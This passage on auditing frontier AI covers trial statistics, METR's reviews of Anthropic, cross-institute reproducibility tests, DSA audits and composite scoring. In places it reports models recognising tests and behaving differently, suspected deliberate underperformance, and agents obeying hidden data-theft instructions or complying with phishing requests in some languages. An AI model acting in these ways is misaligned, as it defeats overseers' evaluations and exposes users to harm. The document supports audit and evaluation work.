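The developer's promise is precise enough to audit, since a missing test would break it. Many safety claims are vaguer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risk as scientists do and publish what they find. Such open-ended work would not strictly be an audit, but it may have to come first, because an auditor can do little with a promise to "keep risks low" until someone has worked out how to measure them.

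Next the auditor has to **secure access**. The contract should state what the auditor may examine, how they must store it, and who will quickly settle any dispute if the company objects. The auditor should be able to test a version of the model without its safeguards, to see how much harm the model could do if they failed. The company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare its next model to pass them. The auditor should also list every request the company refuses, since refusals will affect the audit opinion.

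The auditor then **gathers documents** for each of the five releases, including the test plan, the raw logs, the record of who approved the release, and the release date. If the auditor examines only some of the logs, the auditor should choose which ones. A test report dated a week after the release would be a finding in itself, as would a difference between the company's public statements and its internal documents.

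Interviewing staff after reading the documents helps because the auditor can then ask about contradictions. For example, a written procedure may let a safety manager stop a release, while the people who ran the tests say the manager heard about the last two releases only afterwards. Interviews are good for learning how people really make decisions, but staff opinions are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of a model. The evaluators thought the answers were of little use in judging the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

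### How many clean trials are enough?

The auditor can now test the system by repeating some of the company's tests, running new ones the company has not seen, and attacking the system as a malicious user would. Often the auditor sees no failures and has to work out how much that proves.

Suppose the auditor gives a model *n* tasks and it fails none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs enough trials that a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

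0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no failures. A claim of below 0.1% needs 2,995. As a rough rule, *n* clean trials support a failure rate below 3/*n*. If one trial fails, the auditor needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim.

The 95% refers to the method. A model that fails at least 1% of the time would get through such a test no more than one time in 20. This does not mean that a model with a clean run has a 95% chance of being safe. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

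- **The trials are independent.** If the auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, there are 300 trials. But if the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the auditor really has 30, which support only a rate below about 9.5%.
- **The tasks are a random sample of real use.** A clean run on English questions proves little about customers who write in Polish.
- **The model and its configuration stay the same.** A new filter or tool could change the failure rate.
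- **The auditor recognises every failure.** An auditor who notices only half of them can support a limit of 2%, not 1%.
- **The auditor fixes the number of trials in advance and reports every run.** If a model fails 1% of the time, an auditor who makes up to 20 separate attempts at 299 trials has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run.

Even when all this holds, a small failure rate can be too high. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day with a failure rate just below 0.1% would still fail almost 10,000 times a day. Random trials also reveal little about attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Once one attacker finds a wording that defeats the safeguards, others can copy it, so the auditor has to search for such wordings separately.

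The arithmetic is much less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only about one trial in ten then shows how it treats customers. After 299 clean trials, the auditor can still say that the failure rate in tests is below 1%, but the rate in real use could be almost 10%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take 2,995 clean trials. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials would show how it treats customers.

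In practice, the auditor doesn't know how many tests the model recognises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Auditors can make tests look more like real use, read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and study records of how it behaves with customers. At AAL-2 they would also look inside the model for evidence that it is deliberately underperforming. These methods make a clean run more convincing, but none gives the auditor a reliable figure to replace the 90%.

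### From the findings to an opinion

When the tests are over, the auditor has to weigh the findings, which may conflict. For example, the model may have passed 299 trials, but an engineer mentioned that the company switches off the main filter for one large customer. The trials are still valid for everyone else. The auditor would have to either test that customer's version or state that the conclusion excludes it.

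The auditor then sends the company a draft and lets it correct factual errors it can prove, such as a misread date. If the company only thinks a criticism is too harsh, it can publish its own reply. If the company fixes a fault at this stage, the auditor should report both the fault and the fix, because a regulator may want to know how long the fault lasted.

Finally, the auditor **issues an opinion**. Financial auditors have standard forms for this, and AI auditors could adopt them. A clean opinion means that the auditor had enough evidence and found no serious problem. Otherwise the form depends on what went wrong and how far it spread:

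| | Confined to one part | Affects the conclusion as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a serious problem | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | No opinion |

The developer with five releases would get a clean opinion if it had tested all five models in time and kept to its threshold. If it had skipped the test for one minor release, the auditor might issue a qualified opinion, meaning that the company kept its promise except in that case. Four skipped tests would justify an adverse opinion, meaning that it did not keep its promise. If the company refused to hand over the logs for any release, the auditor should decline to give an opinion, because nobody outside the company could tell whether the tests took place.

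Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents. Under those standards, however, missing evidence normally leads to a qualified opinion or none at all, since the auditor has not shown that anything is wrong. A company with terrible logs might prefer no opinion to an adverse one, because it may sound milder. A regulator can solve this by treating the lack of an opinion as a failed audit whenever the company caused it.

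The opinion should also state its assurance level and what would cause it to expire. At AAL-1, a clean opinion means only that auditors found nothing serious in a brief examination. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically after any change that undermines them, although nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be. They suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems continuously.

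### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR published further reviews in October and November 2026. These two are among the most detailed examples so far of outsiders using private information to check a frontier developer, but neither was a full audit.

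*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out such goals with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

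Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments. But a review published without redactions can still depend on evidence that its readers cannot see. The internal report contained examples, missing from the public version, that made the reviewers think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

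The November work went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

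METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

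Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, so a foreign regulator who relied on it would think METR had measured something broader and more certain.

Private access did let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible but a lower one more likely. Using figures in that report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have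 been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why outsiders cannot check the result

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could share their main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. A table in the paper lists what they saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

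Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate was only 1.4, rather than about two, when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR considered both explanations, along with the private evidence, and settled on about two. Readers know roughly what the private evidence concerns but not what it showed, so they cannot tell whether it justified that figure. A second team of experts could not tell either without access to the evidence.

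METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up has the same weakness. It is a subjective judgement, Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share, and some of the better evidence is redacted. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, according to Brinsa. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, since working faster on an experiment doesn't shorten the wait for a training run.

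The company defends the redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up too. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He has a point, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

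Cotra, who worked on another METR investigation, thinks outside scientists should have to trust evaluators only not to lie, and should be able to judge everything else for themselves. Published evidence also lets them see which evaluators do good work, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. They need not always be this heavy, though. In the spring, METR examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Where secrecy is justified, a regulator or a second evaluator with the same access could check the work in the public's place.

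Evaluators' access has meanwhile improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team has six members, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review took place under the older terms. However, the November assessment shows that a company can give up its veto and still withhold the evidence from readers.

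### The steps that were missing

| Step | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and criteria | One section of a risk report | How fast research is accelerating; no pass mark |
| Secure access | The internal report only | Broad, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| Gather documents | None beyond the report | Internal data on models, computing power and staff |
| Interview staff | No | About 15 interviews |
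| Test the system | No | No |
| Weigh findings | Yes | Yes |
| Let the company respond | Minor changes to wording | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| Issue an opinion | A best guess, with reservations | An estimate with a wide range |

The largest omission is testing. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models in November, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. It had done some testing in a separate engagement. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests on the model, but it still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

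The November assessment lasted long enough for AAL-2 and included the interviews and internal records that level requires. But an AAL-2 auditor would also have repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the models in use were the ones examined. The October review lacked even the direct access to a model that AAL-1 normally involves. A regulator should therefore not infer an audit's level from its length or the evaluator's reputation.

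Neither review covered the whole company or established whether it had complied with a law such as the Illinois act. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

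## Testing whether different auditors get the same result

Outsiders could not recheck METR's estimate. Tests are easier to recheck, since two teams can put the same questions to the same model and compare the scores. Reproducibility is how closely different teams' results agree, while repeatability is how closely results agree when one team reruns the same test under the same conditions. A company with one careful laboratory could have repeatability without reproducibility, but countries that want to compare audits need both.

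Some of the best evidence on reproducibility comes from government AI institutes. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run three joint testing exercises. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, so the reasons the scores differed now matter more than the scores themselves.

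### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, yet the Americans reported 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

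The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the model's output in different ways. If the stored answer is "18" and the model writes "$18.00", the software may mark a correct answer wrong. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK. The standard deviation of the three scores, a measure of their spread, fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

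Almost all of the first gap therefore came from the measurement rather than the model. A regulator who saw only Singapore's first score would have had no reason to doubt it.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers, the teams chose different prompts on purpose:

| Team | Prompt | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
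| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions tuned to the test, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, more than 20 times either margin of error. Both margins may still be correct, because they measured only the uncertainty within each team's own set-up, not how much the score would change if another team wrote the prompt.

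Which prompt is correct depends on what the auditor wants to measure. The British result is closer to what a user who makes little effort would get, and the American result is closer to the best the model can do. For a dangerous ability, an auditor would normally want to measure the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will also try several prompts. If two auditors haven't agreed which of these to measure, their results can appear to contradict each other even when both have done good work.

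### The same test in ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

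Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. An AI model graded each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language graded it again. By the human grades, one of the two tested models gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, except on privacy, where they did worse in English.

The AI grader disagreed with the people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four languages, including English, the figure was 5% or less. An auditor who checked the grader only in English would have concluded that it was fairly reliable and used it in Japanese without knowing that the disagreement rate there was much higher.

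The AI and human graders disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether he could use it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require. The AI grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the human grader thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

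AI graders can also err in the opposite direction, by marking too many responses as unsafe. In an earlier experiment in *All Languages Matter* (2023), two graders differed by about 40 percentage points on the same model, marking 85.1% and 44.8% of its responses as unsafe. People considered only 7.7% unsafe.

Human grades are also an imperfect standard. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that reviewers found room for interpretation even within one language, despite detailed guides and long discussions about the criteria. Some graders in the network's exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers.

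Translation also caused a problem, because a prompt can keep its meaning but no longer test what it was meant to test. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965 and his Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law. It would still test this in the UK, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the two countries could need different answer keys for the same prompt.

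Even identical settings can have different effects in different languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test of ten models in 12 South Asian languages, limits every response to 200 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Models often split South Asian scripts into more tokens per word than English, so the same limit can cut a response off earlier, perhaps before the harmful part.

### Agents, tools and broken tests

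The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The participants came from the same places as those in the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks.

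For the first strand, Singapore gave two agents about 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third group was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post several messages, one of which contained a password. Human graders passed one agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on 23%.

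The participants used two AI graders this time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In one case, an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. In other cases, the agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. People tended to fail the agent because it had started the task, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

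Human graders seem to have disagreed with one another as well. Japan and Australia both checked Singapore's grades for the English responses. On the innocent but risky tasks, the weaker agent's pass rate is 28% in Japan's chapter and 12% in Australia's. With 25 such tasks, that would be seven passes against three. Japan warns that its model labels may not match those in the rest of the paper, but they probably do, because most of its other English figures for this agent are the same as Australia's. The paper does not explain the gap. Perhaps many runs failed for technical reasons, and some graders failed the agent while others marked the run as impossible to judge.

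Language changed the verdict on many individual tasks. South Korea's team compared 239 pairs of English and Korean responses to the same task, and the verdict differed in about a quarter of them. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in nine. In Telugu, both agents carried out a phishing request that they had refused in English.

A higher pass rate in another language did not always mean better safeguards. The agents resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones. If so, a more capable model could be less safe in Farsi.

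Agents also make translation harder because the tools need translating along with the request. In some Telugu tasks, the agent changed a person's name back into English letters and then could not find it in a file that used Telugu script. The Hindi team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with an Indian one, which made the task more realistic for Hindi speakers but also slightly different. I think no general method avoids this trade-off.

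The cyber strand shows how much results can vary even within one team. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's team tested two more models on hacking puzzles, giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle. In a set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on only some of its attempts, and the other solved 39 on only some. A team that allowed one attempt per puzzle could have got a noticeably different list of solved puzzles by repeating the test. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

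Some settings mattered less than the teams had expected. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process produced almost no extra successes, and small changes to the prompt had no significant effect. Making the output more random lowered one model's performance and hardly affected the other's, so a setting that is fair to one model may put another at a disadvantage.

The tests were sometimes broken. Signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. Three countries running that puzzle might have got similar success rates that were all too low.

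In a smaller exercise that followed in June 2026, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested three agents on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They agreed on the tasks, the main features of the agents and the grading criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether the differences affected the findings. For instance, the agent in South Korea's version had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and user took turns. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely.

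This design is closer to real audits in two countries than a test that one institute runs for everyone. But the two environments differed in several ways at once, so a gap between their results could not be traced to a particular difference.

### Why more prompts barely help

Laboratories in other fields describe this kind of disagreement with a simple formula:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

s_r is the standard deviation of results when one team repeats the test, s_L is the standard deviation of persistent differences between teams, and s_R is the total spread a regulator should expect among results from different teams. s_R² is the sum of s_r² and s_L² because the two kinds of error are assumed to be independent.

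Suppose a chatbot breaks its rules in exactly 5% of conversations, and each team tests it with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. Chance in the choice of prompts gives a sampling error of

s_r = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.7 percentage points.

Suppose also that differences in settings and grading give a between-team spread of 1.5 points. This figure is invented, but it lies between the spreads of the GSM8K scores before and after the three institutes aligned their code. The total spread is then

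s_R = √(0.69² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.65 points.

The difference between two teams' results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one team's result. Since 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, two teams may differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 1.65 ≈ 4.6 points, so it would not be unusual for one to report 3% and the other 7%.

The natural response is to use more prompts, but this reduces only the sampling error:

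| Prompts per team | Sampling error, s_r (points) | Total spread, s_R (points) | Expected limit on the gap between two teams (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 costs a hundred times as much and narrows the gap by less than half a point. Adding teams would help much more. One team with 4,000 prompts has a total error of about 1.5 points, while the average of four teams with 1,000 prompts each has an error of 0.8. Averaging helps this much only if the teams' errors are independent. If all four use the same faulty answer key, averaging won't remove the error it causes.

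Estimating s_L requires several teams to run the same test more than once each, so that the scatter within teams can be separated from the scatter between them. The network's exercises were not designed for this. Most of the language results come from a single run, and the first exercise had only three teams, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### Around the pass mark

A between-team spread matters most when a law sets a pass mark. Suppose a chatbot passes if its measured violation rate is 5% or less. With 1,000 prompts per team, the same spread of 1.5 points and errors that follow a bell curve, the results would be roughly:

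| True violation rate | Chance that one team fails the chatbot | Chance that two teams reach opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 19% |
| 4% | 27% | 39% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 7% | 88% | 21% |

A chatbot with a true rate of 4% should pass, but two honest teams would reach different verdicts on it almost 40% of the time. At a true rate of exactly 5%, it is equally likely to pass or fail.

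Companies could exploit this by quietly hiring several teams. A chatbot with a true rate of 7% has a 12% chance of passing with any one team, but a 32% chance of passing with at least one of three, even if none of them is lenient or dishonest.

A regulator could make the test stricter to allow for the error. If it required a measured rate of about 2.3% or less, a chatbot with a true rate of 5% would pass only one time in 20. But a chatbot with a true rate of 2%, well within the law, would then fail more than 40% of the time. That failure rate might be acceptable in a test for help with biological weapons, but would be hard to justify in a test for rude replies.

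Reducing the spread between teams is better for everyone. If the spread fell from 1.5 points to 0.5, the expected limit on the gap between two teams would fall from 4.6 points to 2.4, and the regulator could set the stricter mark at 3.6%.

### Several audit firms, one European law

Many audits produce judgements instead of scores. Audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, are a good place to look for disagreement between auditors. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission has issued common rules for the audits and a template for the reports.

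The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited the platforms of Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Readers can compare the reports' conclusions duty by duty.

Comparing two firms' audits of different platforms gives little evidence of whether the firms apply the law in the same way. Suppose one firm gives a platform two negative conclusions out of 40 and another firm gives a different platform six. The second firm may be stricter, the second platform may be worse, or both, and the two reports alone aren't enough to tell which.

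The platforms differ in ways that affect the audit. TikTok has many young users and relies heavily on recommendations, while volunteers write and moderate most of Wikipedia. Online marketplaces must check the identity of their traders, a duty that doesn't apply to an encyclopaedia. Each platform also gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and some platforms may have set tougher benchmarks than others. Each platform also chose its own auditor, so the more lenient auditors may have ended up with the worse platforms.

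The law's wording also leaves room for judgement, since platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks to society. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether 200 moderators are enough for a language with five million speakers. They would also be judging different risks and different measures on each platform.

Overall opinions are even harder to compare than individual conclusions, because under the Commission's rules a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose two firms, one slightly stricter than the other, audit equally good platforms with 40 duties each. If the more lenient firm gives a negative conclusion on each duty 2% of the time, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. If the stricter firm does so 5% of the time, the chance is about 87%. A platform with fewer duties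 is also less likely to get a negative overall opinion, all else being equal.

Some comparisons are a little more informative. EY audited platforms belonging to both Google and Meta, so differences between those reports are not due to the choice of firm, though they may be due to different teams within it. If a platform changes auditor, the two auditors' reports cover the same company, but the company may have improved or got worse between audits.

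The clearest test is to have two firms audit the same platform in the same year. In the example above, suppose the first firm also audited the second platform and gave it three negative conclusions, one more than it gave the first platform. The difference between the platforms would then account for one of the four extra negative conclusions. The other three would come from the second firm's stricter approach or from chance.

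Even then, simple agreement can mislead. If two firms each give positive conclusions 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of duties by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the firms agreed on 86% of duties, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 86% agreement would be a poor result even though it looks high.

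### Bringing results closer together

The cheapest remedy for differences between testing teams is a reference model. Each team would test the same frozen model before an audit, much as a laboratory checks its scales with a known weight. If most teams find a violation rate of 5% and one finds 8%, that team should look for the cause before it tests anything else. Institutes would need to be able to store and run the model themselves, because NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to best practice, warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. They would also need to replace the reference model from time to time, since a team that measures an old chatbot accurately may still make mistakes with a new agent.

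Shared test code would remove accidental differences like those in the first exercise. In the cyber strand of the second exercise, participants agreed on prompts and software in advance, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that this saved time reviewing the results. The guide also asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the code and all the settings, so that another team can find the cause of a difference.

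Sharing code has two drawbacks. Everyone who uses the code repeats its mistakes, as with the misnamed file, so an independent version is still worth building occasionally. Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports the Canadian institute's view that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Institutes could exchange this material privately, but an ordinary audit firm might not get it.

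NAAIMES recommends that teams always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but lets their prompts differ if the purpose is to find the best a model can do. Teams that tune their prompts should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise, a high score may reflect prompts tuned to those particular questions.

Shared grading rules work best when they leave little to interpret. Baek and colleagues broke each task into between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. They might ask whether an agent had put an API key, a kind of password for software, in an email, rather than whether it had disclosed "sensitive information". They also marked a criterion as not applicable if the agent never got far enough to face the risk, and counted how often this happened. Otherwise, an agent that leaked nothing only because it failed to send any email could be recorded as behaving well.

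Graders who answer only narrow questions may miss an agent leaking something that no criterion mentions, so people should still read a sample of the results. NAAIMES want evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Judging by the second exercise, evaluators should do this separately in every language.

For audits that rest on judgement, the most useful remedy is a blind re-audit. A second firm would receive the same evidence for a random sample of duties and assess it without seeing the first firm's conclusions. Singapore took a similar precaution in the third exercise, when it kept the AI grades off the main sheet that human graders used. Re-auditing four duties out of 40 at each of 20 platforms would give 80 comparisons a year, enough to reveal a large difference between firms. These comparisons would not test whether the first firm had gathered the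 right evidence, so in a few re-audits the second firm should gather its own.

The last remedy is to report the uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists uncertainty estimates among the points the network's members agree on, though they have not settled how flexible a common report template should be. The usual margin of error covers only sampling, and for the chatbot with a measured violation rate of 5%, it would give a range of about 3.6–6.4%. Including the differences between teams widens this to 1.8–8.2%, and a regulator with a 5% pass mark needs to see the wider range.

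## Turning audit results into scores and rankings

A full audit report contains too many figures for most buyers to compare, so someone usually condenses the findings into a score, and people soon use the scores to rank products. Auditors in two countries could agree on every finding about two products and still rank them in opposite orders, because scoring involves choices that no test can settle.

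### From findings to one number

Suppose auditors examine two customer-service chatbots, A and B, for safety, ethics and legal compliance. They first choose an indicator for each area. For safety, they measure how often each chatbot carries out a harmful request, which is 1% of the time for A and 4% for B. For ethics, a panel scores how fairly each chatbot treats different groups of customers, giving A 50 out of 100 and B 80. For compliance, A meets 12 of 20 legal requirements and B meets 14. The auditors leave out the developers' risk management because that score would describe the company and be the same for every product it sells.

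Next, the auditors put the indicators on one scale. Compliance is easy, since 12 out of 20 is 60% and 14 is 70%. For safety, they decide that a chatbot with no failures earns 100 points and one that fails 10% of the time earns none, so A gets 90 and B gets 60. Then they weight the three scores and combine them, in this case by taking an average:

| | Safety | Ethics | Compliance | Average, equal weights | Average, safety counted twice | At least 55 on everything? |
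|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 72.5 | No |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70.0 | 67.5 | Yes |

Suppose A scores 90 for safety, 50 for ethics and 60 on a third dimension. With equal weights, B ranks above A. If safety counts twice, A scores (2 × 90 + 50 + 60) / 4 = 72.5 and ranks above B. If the auditors require at least 55 on every dimension, A fails because of its ethics score, whatever the weights.

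The order changes when safety has more than 40% of the weight and the other two dimensions share the rest equally. If one regulator gave safety 35% and another gave it 45%, both would be treating it as the most important dimension, but they would choose different winners.

The scale can matter as much as the weights. If the auditors had set zero points at a failure rate of 20% instead of 10%, A would have scored 95 for safety and B 80. B would then win by 77.5 to 75 even with safety counted twice, although the test results and weights are unchanged.

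An average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. The auditors could instead multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which penalises uneven results. With equal weights, that gives A 64.6 and B 69.5, so B's lead grows from 3.3 points to 4.9. A chatbot that scored zero for ethics would get zero overall, even if it scored well on safety.

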